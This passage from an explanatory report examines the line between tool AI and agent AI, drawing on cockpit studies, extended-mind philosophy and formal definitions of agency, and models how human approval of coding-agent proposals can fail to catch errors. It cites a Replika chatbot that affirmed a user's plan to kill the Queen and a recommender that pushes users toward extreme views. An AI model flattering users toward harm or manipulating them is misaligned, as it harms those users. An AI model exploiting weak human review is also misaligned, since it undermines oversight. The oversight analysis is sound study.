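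The account is deliberately simplified. Hutchins took the steps from an airline's operations manual and drew on his experience as a pilot and as an observer on more than 100 flights. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds. He has good evidence of how the procedure works when crews follow it, but he didn't measure how many mistakes each check catches.

### Turning a memory task into a visual one

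Without speed bugs, a pilot has to remember a speed, read the dial and compare two numbers, whereas a pilot with them only has to see whether the needle is near a marker. Hutchins objected to the common description of the bugs as a memory aid, because they leave the pilot's memory unchanged. The pilot instead does a different, easier task, and the bugs are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

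An orange pointer on the same dial, the salmon bug, marks the target speed for the approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle touches any part of it, the pilots can tell without subtracting that the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The engineer behind a similar instrument told Hutchins that they had chosen the width for another reason, to avoid hiding more than one large mark on the scale at a time. When the monitoring pilot says "five knots fast", the flying pilot's task changes again, from looking to listening, which frees their eyes for other instruments.

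Designers can undo such benefits without removing any information. Many newer cockpits replaced the round dial with a digital tape that displays the speed as a number on a moving scale. Hollan and colleagues found that pilots rarely think of speed as a number. They see where the needle sits among the speeds that matter, and the tapes removed that layout. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins mentioned at least one fatal accident that investigators linked to pilots losing track of their speed while using a tape. One accident is weak evidence against a type of display, but Boeing went back to a round dial, drawn on a screen, for the 737-700.

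The same problem arises in code review. A developer who reads the rounding command in the repaired tax code has to know what Python does with 18.5 to find the error. If she instead sees the result of a worked order, with 18 next to 19, she only has to notice that the two numbers differ. A report from tool AI could present the evidence either way, so we can infer little about how hard a choice will be from the fact that the tool leaves it to a person.

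### What it takes to catch an error

Hutchins argued that someone can detect an error only by comparing at least two representations of the same thing. In the late 1980s, a major airline wanted fewer aircraft to stray from their assigned altitudes. It had one pilot set the new altitude, announce it and keep pointing at the display until the other pilot had read the number aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the opportunities to catch an error from four to eight.

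A chance to catch a mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone will, however, and some comparisons can't reveal a mistake at all. Suppose the monitoring pilot picks the 112,000-pound card by accident. Both pilots set their bugs from it, so the two dials agree with each other and with the card. Only comparing the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel can reveal the mistake, because the panel's figure doesn't come from the card. Hutchins pointed out that the card and the panel are close together, which makes this check easy.

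A coding agent that writes both a repair and its tests can produce the same kind of empty agreement. If it wrongly assumes that the shop rounds halves to the nearest even number, both its code and its test may use 18 cents, and the test will pass. The shop's check worked because the developer took the 19 from the tax rules. Anyone who counts how often people review an agent's work should therefore also ask where the standard of comparison came from.

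The position of a display also determines who can catch an error. Captains on automated aircraft complained that they had trouble supervising their first officers' use of the flight computer because each pilot's unit was hard to see from the other seat. Autopilot modes caused a different problem. Extending the speed brakes makes the aircraft descend faster in one mode and more slowly in another, and the display shows only the mode's abbreviated name, so a pilot could see everything a colleague did and still not know what effect it would have. A person who has to approve an unfamiliar command from a coding agent has much the same problem.

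### Judgments with and without a single source

Not every judgment can be traced to one person. Suppose an air traffic controller tells a crew to descend 12,000 feet before a point 30 nautical miles ahead. At a ground speed of 300 knots they have six minutes, so they need to descend at 2,000 feet a minute. In an older aircraft such as the DC-10, a pilot works this out mentally. On a Boeing with a map display, the pilot enters the new altitude and adjusts the rate of descent while watching a green arc that marks where the aircraft will reach that altitude. If the arc is on the near side of the point, the rate is high enough.

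Hutchins argued that this calculation is spread across the pilot, the display and the aircraft's response, rather than happening entirely in the computer or entirely in the pilot's head. The pilot never divides anything, and the computer has no record that the altitude and the point belong together.

No single part of the system therefore worked out the rate of descent, but the controller clearly decided that the aircraft should be at that altitude by that point. In the terms used for coding agents, the controller made the planning decision, while several parts of the system together made the execution decision. This is some support for treating the two kinds of decision separately, though a cockpit has unusually strict rules about who may decide what. In an ordinary coding session, a planning decision can also emerge gradually, for example when a developer accepts three small suggestions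 that together change what the program is for.

### The stronger claim about minds

Hutchins could describe the cockpit's memory without claiming that a card is part of a pilot's mind. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further, arguing that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's cognitive process.

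One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers asked readers to imagine a brain implant that turned shapes as quickly as the computer does. If we would call the implant's work thinking, they saw no good reason not to call turning the shape with the button thinking too.

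Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They said the same of Otto, because the note guides his actions as her memory guides hers. If a twin of Otto's had written 51st Street by mistake, the two men could have identical brains and bodies and still have different beliefs.

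They named four features that make the notebook a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were less sure that the last feature is necessary. They thought the word "belief" applies less and less clearly as features go missing. Other people could also qualify, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes.

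The chatbot's unread reply only partly resembles Otto's notes. The developer got it easily and accepted it automatically, as Otto does with his notes, but she had never considered how to round half a cent, so the reply couldn't preserve an earlier judgment of hers. Automatic acceptance helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, yet in the shop it led the developer to adopt somebody else's decision. If the earlier judgment is optional, a person can be closely integrated with an AI system and still have very little say in what it contributes.

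### Is being connected enough?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that two things can be coupled, meaning that each affects the other, without one being part of the other. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Coffee, similarly, may change how a mathematician thinks without becoming part of the thinking. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa wrote that most people recognise the simplest versions as fallacious, but that supporters of extended cognition underestimate how often those versions still appear in the literature.

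Clark rejected the charge in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006). Supporters of the extended mind don't have to say that a pencil thinks, any more than a neuroscientist has to say that a single brain cell does. Their claim is about the larger system. The argument about Otto also appeals to what the notes do for him, not just to his contact with them. Adams and Aizawa can still ask why doing the same job is enough. Piredda explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) that they accept that extended cognition is logically possible but deny that it actually occurs. They also complain that its supporters lack a "mark of the cognitive", a test for which processes count as thinking. Piredda defends the extended mind against both criticisms.

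Later writers loosened the comparison with the brain, pointing out that a useful tool often does something a brain can't. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives the example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who kept up an enormous repertoire of parts using props, written plots and the layout of the stage, none of which works like a memory in the head. Osler also treats distribution as a matter of degree. Following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, she lists dimensions of integration between a person and a tool, including how much information passes between them, how long the connection lasts, how far the person trusts the tool and how personal it is. Otto's notebook scores high on most of these, while a tourist's metro map scores low.

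Degrees of integration make it easier to describe intermediate cases. They don't refute Adams and Aizawa, who could agree that the notebook is tightly integrated with Otto and still deny that it does any thinking. But researchers can trace a judgment without settling that dispute. The number on the speed card affects when the slats come out, whether or not the card is part of anyone's mind.

Osler applies the idea to people who form or strengthen delusions while talking to chatbots. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It told him he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that a chatbot in such a case serves both as a place to keep thoughts and as something like another person who confirms them. Chail had what seemed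 like a second opinion, but it was built from what he had told the chatbot, so it failed as a check in the same way as a pilot's second dial set from the wrong card.

### AI as an extension of the user

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. The long history of such systems is a good answer to anyone who thinks relying on outside help is unnatural, but it helps less in judging a particular system, since the round dial and the digital tape both belong to that history.

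Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, tried to specify more precisely which systems extend a person. They defined a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves their cognition, and whose benefit disappears when it is taken away. The person may then be worse off than before they had it, if their own skills have weakened. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. They wrote *A* for the person and *E* for the AI system, and distinguished several arrangements of the two, which translation illustrates.

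| Notation | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* ← *E* | The system replaces the person | It translates a whole novel in one go |
| *A* + *E* | The two collaborate as separate parties | Each translates some of the chapters |
| *A*[*E*] | The system extends the person | A translator sends it passages, learns where it fails and corrects it |
| *A*<sub>*E*</sub> | The person has absorbed the system's methods | A translator picks up its better phrasings and works alone |

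Hernández-Orallo and Vold called the system's lack of autonomy "crucial" to counting it as an extension instead of a collaborator. An AI extender therefore resembles tool AI, but it also has to work closely with the person. The chatbot in the shop didn't work closely with the developer, who sent one request, received a finished block of code and used it unread. This is much closer to having a novel translated in one go. The chatbot was a tool by Karnofsky's standard because it only reported, but by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's standard the developer had outsourced the job. How far the software can act alone is a separate question from how closely a person works with it, and people debating tool AI have mostly considered only the first.

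Their removal test is less decisive than it looks. A power cut would also end the benefit of the translation system, but nobody would count the power station as part of the translator's mind. What counts as part of the mind therefore depends mostly on the requirement of close coupling, and they admitted that its limits are blurry.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold also noticed a gap in regulation. If the law forbids autonomous systems in some job, or requires a human in the loop, a company can employ a person who relies on the AI for the judgment. That person may also take the blame for mistakes, as a doctor might after following a diagnosis system. The two warned that rules covering only autonomous systems could produce extended "zombies", people employed to get around the rules. A law based only on who performs the final action would not cover this arrangement.

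### When the material suggests the next move

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that older theories of extended cognition relied on tools being passive, like the notebook Otto writes in. Some accounts gave materials a larger role, such as studies of potters whose ideas develop as the clay responds to their hands, but even in these only the potter had purposes. They compared generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements.

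They coined the word "midtention" for creation that lies between what a person intends alone and what a tool merely helps with. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person still feels some agency or authorship over the result. In their opening example, a speaker can't find the word to describe a philosopher's writing, a colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as exactly what they meant. An AI system could offer the word instead.

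Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo described such cases along two dimensions. Width is how much context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the contributions mix. The scale runs from finished texts at the shallow end, through sentences, single words and movements too small to notice, to direct links to the brain at the deep end. Midtention is in the middle. Code completion, which suggests the next few words as a programmer types, is therefore a better example of it than a coding agent that returns a finished repair some time later. They would class most exchanges with such an agent as conversation.

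Limiting AI to suggestions may make its influence harder to trace. Code completion looks more harmless than a coding agent because it only offers text, which the programmer can ignore. But its contributions can be so small and frequent that the programmer no longer knows which ideas were whose. A coding agent takes more actions, yet the boundary between its work and the developer's is easy to see.

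The definition's weak point is its reliance on the sense of authorship, because people can feel in charge when they aren't. Pérez-Verdugo's earlier example was a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's swing, while the player feels only a good, uninterrupted stroke. The two philosophers recognised the problem and gave a commercial example, in which a diner hesitates over the wine list and a voice in their AI glasses suggests a wine whose maker has paid for the mention. The diner may honestly say it was the wine they wanted. To find out where the choice came from, a researcher would need a record of what the glasses suggested and when, as well as the diner's account.

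### Aligning the pair

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) applied the idea to alignment research. They argued that the person and the AI should be aligned together, because AI already affects what people notice, which options they consider and how they reason. In their view, constraining an AI system as if it were separate from its users can't ensure safety. In their approach, which they called cognitive co-regulation, the person and the AI constrain each other. People would keep responsibility for goals, values and interpretation, and AI would contribute large-scale pattern recognition and rapid inference. Their main worry was "unstructured delegation", which can leave people without the skills to judge what they have handed over.

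Gutoreva and colleagues answered three objections. The first is that AI has no real goals or intentions and so can't regulate anything jointly with a person. They replied that they were concerned only with how the interaction affects behaviour and thinking. The second is that existing work on human supervision of automation already covers the problem. They replied that this work is based on the assumption that a supervisor can always regain control, whereas agents that run through many steps can break the supervision before anyone recovers it. The third is that real coordination requires equal partners. They replied that people often coordinate well while contributing unequally.

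The reply about supervision is too strong. A developer who stops an agent and restores the saved files has regained control, at least if the agent changed nothing outside those files. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Gutoreva and colleagues' own acknowledgment that conclusions drawn mainly from chatbots may not hold for agents working over long periods. They also said that nobody had directly validated their framework.

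One of the measures they proposed shows what is still missing. They suggested that researchers gauge how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much knowing one party's choices reduces uncertainty about the other's. If *h* is the human's choice and *a* the AI's, the formula is:

*I*(*H*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *a*) log₂ [ *p*(*h*, *a*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*a*)) ]

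Suppose a developer and an AI repeatedly choose between two designs, each design is chosen half the time, and the developer and AI always agree. Each of the two matching pairs has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if their choices were independent, so the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. The result is the same whether the AI carries out whatever the developer picks or the developer accepts whatever the AI picks, because swapping the two parties does not change the formula. Mutual information can therefore show that their choices are closely connected, but not who is leading.

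Gutoreva and colleagues also proposed a more promising measure: how far people's answers diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. If similar people facing the same problem choose differently when the AI suggests something else, the suggestion had some effect on the choice.

### Which part is the agent?

The study of the cockpit has a similar limitation. Hutchins followed the landing speeds through a booklet, two voices, two dials and two pilots, and treated each as something that holds or passes on a representation, which let him compare a card with a memory. Suppose the airline replaced the monitoring pilot with a program that read the weight, found the speeds and announced them. The diagram of information flow would hardly change. It would also change little if the program moved the slat handle whenever the needle reached a speed bug, although by the usual definitions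 the program would have gone from tool AI to agent AI. Hutchins does make clear who may call for the slats and who moves the handle, but those duties came from airline procedure, not from his theory.

Some supporters of distributed cognition seem willing to grant a form of agency to a whole crew or organisation, apart from the agency of its members. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere thought this unnecessary. Giere (2006) modelled distributed cognitive systems on the Hubble Space Telescope, where scientists and instruments together produce knowledge that none of them could produce alone. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, he accepted that the cognition is spread over people and instruments but held that the agency remains ordinary human agency.

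That is easy to accept for a telescope, which doesn't choose what to look at. A coding agent is a harder case, because it chooses its next step based on what it has just found. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argued that generative AI is not an autonomous agent, because its output has the structure of human purposes but the system has no purposes of its own. They compared it to a program that can direct traffic sensibly by designing road signs, without understanding what a road is. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, by contrast, assumed that some AI systems are autonomous and others aren't. Neither pair derived its answer from how information moves.

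In the shop, the method can trace the 19 cents from the developer's page to the coding agent's second repair. Whether that repair was an agent's choice or another step in a process the developer had set up depends on what counts as an agent, which some researchers have tried to define formally.

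## Attempts at a precise line between tool and agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as systems that would change how they behave if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that wants a profit fits this definition because it will change its prices if its customers become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent because it won't grow if the pipe gets wider. An experimenter can test for this response without knowing in advance what a system is trying to do.

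### A test based on changed consequences

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table repeats the calculation for other conditions.

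| Chance of ending up where it heads | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that has learned the new conditions will head left in the second and third rows. In the third row, it heads away from where the cheese probably is so that it slides towards the cheese. A wind-up toy facing right would go right in all four rows.

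To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues draw a diagram of the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. They give each of these a "mechanism", a second variable that fixes how it depends on the others. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing. The experimenter then does three things:

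1. Change one mechanism, leave the others alone, let the mouse learn the new conditions and see whether its rule changes.
2. Make the mouse's choice stop affecting where it ends up. If the rule no longer responds to the location of the cheese, it responded before because of what the choice could achieve.
3. Make the mouse's position stop affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse now ignores the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to the cheese.

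Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent always chooses the best option open to it.

This definition has some surprising results. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, the process that trains a program by reinforcement learning is usually an agent, while the finished program usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

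The shop's coding agent adapted while it worked, since it saw 18 cents where it needed 19 and changed the rounding command. The chatbot is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues note that an experimenter can tell a person that an action now has different consequences. The developer could likewise have told the chatbot that Python rounds 18.5 down to 18, and it would probably have written different code. The definition therefore doesn't clearly separate the two systems.

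The test is more useful for asking what a system adapts to. A recommendation system can earn more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, which are easier to predict. As a safeguard, earlier researchers had proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues showed that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If programmers trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. By their test, the system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though it only displays things.

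The same test can be applied to Karnofsky's tool, though this extension is the report's own. Google Maps adapts to the roads by proposing another route when a bridge closes. If drivers began doing the opposite of whatever they read, a tool in Karnofsky's sense would still display the best route, while a system that aimed to get cars onto a particular road would display a different one.

### The answer depends on the frame

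Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can label the same variable a decision or a goal depending on which other variables the diagram includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) illustrates this problem with an example that has the same causal structure as the mouse example. The procedure identifies an agent in it only if the diagram includes mechanism variables.

The procedure also fails when a person and a robot share a goal but only the person knows exactly what it is, so the robot has to learn it by watching. In this case, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix in later work, though Hutchins might have found it a fair description of the pair.

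Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid the problem. They start from four conditions that philosophers and biologists commonly require of an agent, and claim that each depends on a prior choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. But a person holding a stick can feel the ground with it, and we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick.
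- An agent is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't, and a bird flapping its wings is. In less obvious cases the verdict depends on which causes the observer includes, as it does in Kenton and colleagues' diagrams.
- An agent has a goal. But we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so we need some rule for dismissing empty goals.
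- An agent adapts. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change in the program's rule counts.

Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical. They offer no formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choice arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than they need. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but traffic courts measure it relative to the road because that suits their purpose. For tool AI, the purpose of the distinction also supplies a frame, in which the boundary should include everyone who could have refused the plan.

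Other writers have replaced the yes-or-no question with a list of features. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires a closed loop, in which the system observes, decides, acts and uses the result to choose its next step. This excludes both a single chatbot reply and a fixed script. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from task to task, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, that grades a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. A system that foresees only the immediate outcome of an action, for instance, scores lower on foresight than one that anticipates delayed effects.

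Grading agency by degree avoids a forced choice between tool and agent, but different scales can rate the same behaviour differently. On the scale for independent operation, a system that keeps asking for clarification is less of an agent than one that makes reasonable assumptions and continues. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that waiting or asking can be highly agentic, because a system may do so to stay within what people have authorised. If that is right, a coding agent doesn't become a tool by choosing to ask for permission.

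### Five tests for the division of work

These accounts classify software, but the safety argument for tool AI also depends on what the person does. It therefore needs tests that cover both the software and the person. The five tests below are this report's own selection from the arguments about tool AI and from distributed cognition.

The easiest criterion to observe is who carries out the action, and it correctly separates a satnav from a self-driving car. But it would classify a backup script that runs unattended every night as an agent, and few people would call it one. The criterion can also miss agents that act through people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can pay people to go somewhere in person or to use access that depends on their identity. If an AI system orders a courier to deliver a parcel, the courier carries out the action even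 though the system decided on it.

We could instead ask who set the goal. By that test, the closely specified coding agent is a tool, as it arguably should be. Unfortunately, so is the self-driving car, since the passenger chose the airport, and so is nearly any commercial agent that works on a customer's request.

John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a narrower version in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*. They suggest that an AI system is corrigible, meaning open to correction by people, to the extent that we can usefully think of it as a tool. Their account builds on an earlier post, *what is a tool*, which observes that people make plans with gaps in them. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Las Vegas may choose the main roads and leave the petrol stops for later. A tool makes a recurring kind of gap easy to fill. It should do so without disturbing the rest of the plan, so a screwdriver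 that shoots flames from its back is a bad tool for building wooden houses. In practice, people also need to see what the tool is doing and correct it, as when a drill lets its user feel the resistance rise.

On this account, the user has to work out what they want and which parts of the problem to hand over. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nobody can ask a tool to "solve alignment" while confused about what that would involve. The shop's chatbot was a poor tool by their standard because its repair also determined how to treat half cents.

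Another possible test is to call the AI a tool if the person makes most of the decisions. A translator who corrects a machine's draft sentence by sentence easily meets this test. But a developer who picks every file name while the AI decides what the program is for could meet it too, because there are so many file names.

Whether the person can catch errors is another possible test for a tool, but it has counterexamples in both directions. It fits the developer's case, since the worked orders let her catch errors and the pasted reply, which she never looked at, didn't. But a calculator is still a tool even though someone multiplying two eight-digit numbers will rarely notice one wrong digit in the answer. A homeowner may also spot a builder's mistakes, and that doesn't make the builder a tool.

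The last test is whether replacing the person would change the result. If anyone could have pasted the chatbot's reply with the same result, the developer contributed no judgment. Whoever wrote the coding agent's instructions did contribute judgment, because someone ignorant of the tax rules would have produced a different result. The test is close to the advice in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* to seek human judgment where it changes the decision and let code do the checks it does better. But two competent accountants would apply the same rule to the shop's order, so swapping them changes nothing, even though both use judgment. The substitute therefore has to be someone who accepts every proposal. The comparison must also include wrong proposals, because a careful reviewer who sees only good ones will accept them all too and look useless.

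### Judging and executing

The tests work better together. The grid below, which is also this reference's own, sorts cases by who executes the work and who judges it. Judging here means deciding what result is wanted and what counts as reaching it, with a real chance to decide otherwise.

| | A person executes | The AI executes |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges | A driver compares a route planner's suggestions and follows one | A coding agent carries out the developer's page of instructions |
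| The AI judges | A developer pastes a chatbot's code unread | A coding agent told only "fix the tax" picks a rule and changes the program |

The usual labels follow the columns, with tools on the left and agents on the right. The safety argument depends on the rows, because a person can stop a bad plan only by judging it. A chatbot whose user obeys it is in the tool column but offers little of that protection. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected companies to hire people as a way around rules on autonomous systems, and those people would be in the same cell.

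*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) supports the separation. It distinguishes handing over operations from handing over "governance", which covers the goal, the criteria, the next step, the stopping point and the final judgment. An AI system can gain influence over governance by framing the problem or recommending when to stop, even if it does no more of the work than before. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests that two dimensions may be too few. Its participants treated four things as separate: how much work the AI does, how involved they are themselves, how much the AI leads, and who has authority over important decisions.

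Each cell describes one use of a product rather than the product itself. A driver who stops comparing routes and follows every instruction moves down a row, even though the route planner has not changed. Someone who inspects only the product can still establish that it has no means of executing anything.

### What judging consists of

To place someone in the upper row, a researcher needs to see judgment in a record of what that person did. In *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought*, Parsons (2026) defines judgment as the capacity to manage commitments, which means deciding what to accept, reject, check, postpone, revise or endorse when the answer is uncertain. Parsons breaks judgment into eight acts.

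| Judgment | What the person decides | A visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Whether to involve AI at this step | Drafting before prompting |
| Bounding | What the AI may propose within the task | A prompt with criteria and exclusions |
| Stabilizing | Which suggestions later work must respect | Marking assumptions as provisional or fixed |
| Scrutinizing | What to check, and how | Asking for sources or counterexamples |
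| Integrating | How to fit the output into existing work | Rewriting it or using only part |
| Limiting | What to keep out of the AI's hands | Taking options from it but not the final evaluation |
| Revising | What else must change when an assumption does | Going back to earlier sections |
| Owning | What to endorse and answer for | Qualifying a claim before sharing it |

Parsons compares two people writing an analytical memo. One asks an AI for a finished draft and accepts it with little checking. The other starts with an outline, asks the AI only for counterarguments, checks a claim it cites, revises the text and takes responsibility for the final position. The memos might be equally coherent, so a reader who saw only them couldn't tell which writer had exercised judgment.

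In the shop, the developer who wrote instructions was bounding when she told the agent to leave the refund code alone, and stabilizing when she gave it three orders to match. The developer who pasted the reply initiated the use of AI and did little else, though customers will still hold her responsible for the tax. Parsons insists that people remain responsible however much the AI contributes. This is a claim about who ought to answer for the result, and it can be true even if nobody judged the result.

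The taxonomy comes from a short conceptual paper with no data on how often two observers would classify the same session the same way. Some of the boundaries look hard to apply. For example, keeping the tax rule outside the agent's control could count as limiting, because it withholds a decision, or as bounding, because it constrains the task. Traces can also be misleading, since someone may ask for sources from habit and never open them.

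### Tools assembled into something else

Wentworth argued in 2022 that a system made of tool-like parts isn't necessarily tool-like itself. He understands transistors well, and they don't model their users or try to preserve themselves, but engineers can build agent AI out of them if agent AI is possible at all. A person can also judge every part of a job and still miss what the whole does. For example, Wentworth wrote that supervising each logic gate in a running program would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

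Kenton and colleagues use a small example called actor-critic, a common design for reinforcement learning. The critic tries only to estimate accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor just takes the action with the highest estimate. Together, the two act to increase reward. A coarser diagram that merges them shows this, but one that treats the critic as the sole agent wrongly suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings.

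Wentworth's point applies to coding agents, whose abilities come from combining a model with a harness. It also applies when a person approves commands one at a time, since forty commands can each look harmless but together replace the shop's tax rule.

People build enormous systems whose behaviour they understand, usually by keeping the parts separate and controlling how they interact. This is consistent with Wentworth's argument, which is that engineers can't conclude a system is a safe tool just because each part is one. They also have to check how the parts combine, which is harder.

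### Why counting decisions doesn't settle it

A person's percentage share of the decisions in a session depends on how planning and execution are weighted. Suppose a session involves 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions. The person makes 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, which are about the averages that Anthropic measured for Claude Code. If every decision counts equally, the person's share is 7 + 6 = 13 decisions out of 40, or 32.5%. If planning and execution count equally, however many decisions each involves, the share is the average of 70% and 20%, or 45%.

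In general, if planning has a weight of *w* and execution has the rest, the person's share is:

share = 0.7*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.5*w*

The person's share passes 50% when *w* exceeds 0.6. Someone who gives planning two thirds of the weight will therefore conclude that the person is mostly in charge, while someone who counts each decision once will conclude the opposite about the same session. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the decisions. If every execution decision is split into three, the person's share drops to 25% (7 + 18 = 25 out of 100 decisions), though nobody has acted differently.

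The same total can also describe opposite arrangements. Someone who makes all 10 planning decisions and 3 of the execution decisions scores 32.5%. Someone who makes none of the planning decisions and 13 of the execution decisions gets the same score, although the two belong in different rows of the grid.

Keeping separate figures for planning and execution solves this problem but leaves two others. An average of 70% across many sessions could mean that people usually make 7 in 10 planning decisions, or that they make all of them in 70% of sessions and none in the rest. The figures also don't show how much each decision mattered. A person who chose nine details of a report's layout and left its conclusion to the AI would score 90% on planning. These calculations are this reference's own, and they suggest that researchers should publish the distribution of shares across sessions, along with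 the important decisions the AI made.

### What an approval rate can hide

Approval rates may look like better evidence of control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives one such figure, that users accept 93% of permission prompts. What that implies depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, *d* the error-catching rate, and *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer approves *p*(1 − *d*) wrong proposals and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) good ones, as shares of the total. Together these make:

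approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

This model and the examples that follow are this reference's own construction. Each column describes 1,000 proposals and leads to the same approval rate.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals (*p*) | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught (*d*) | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Good proposals rejected (*f*) | 0% | 1.4% | 7% |
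| Wrong proposals rejected | 70 | 60 | 21 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | 240 | 279 |
| Good proposals rejected | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| Total approved | 930 | 930 | 930 |

The careful reviewer lets no errors through. With the inattentive reviewer, 24% of all proposals are errors that get approved. The random reviewer rejects 7% of proposals without looking at them, so the approval rate is also 93%. Replacing a reviewer with a rubber stamp would change the outcome once for every rejection, so the replacement test can't distinguish these reviewers either unless someone checks which changes were improvements.

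With a 93% approval rate, the reviewer has stopped errors in at most the 7% of proposals that were rejected. If an audit found that 30% of all proposals were wrong, at least 23% of all proposals must have been errors that the reviewer approved.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about what a human check accomplishes. Suppose an error that goes ahead takes an hour to repair, a wrongly rejected proposal wastes 5 minutes, and each review takes 30 seconds. Over 1,000 proposals, the careful reviewer saves 70 hours of repairs and spends a little over 8 hours reviewing, for a net gain of about 62 hours. The inattentive reviewer's net gain is nearly as large, about 51 hours, but 240 hours of repairs remain. A check can therefore help a lot without making the result safe, and a company could truthfully report a large benefit from human review while most errors got through.

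The costs are invented, and it is unrealistic to give every error the same cost when one command might delete a database. The model also treats *d* as a fixed property of the reviewer, but Hutchins's cockpit example suggests that it depends on what the reviewer can compare the proposal with. Approval records alone aren't enough to measure *d*, because researchers also have to know which proposals were wrong. They can audit a sample afterwards, or plant errors and see who notices.

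### Predictions

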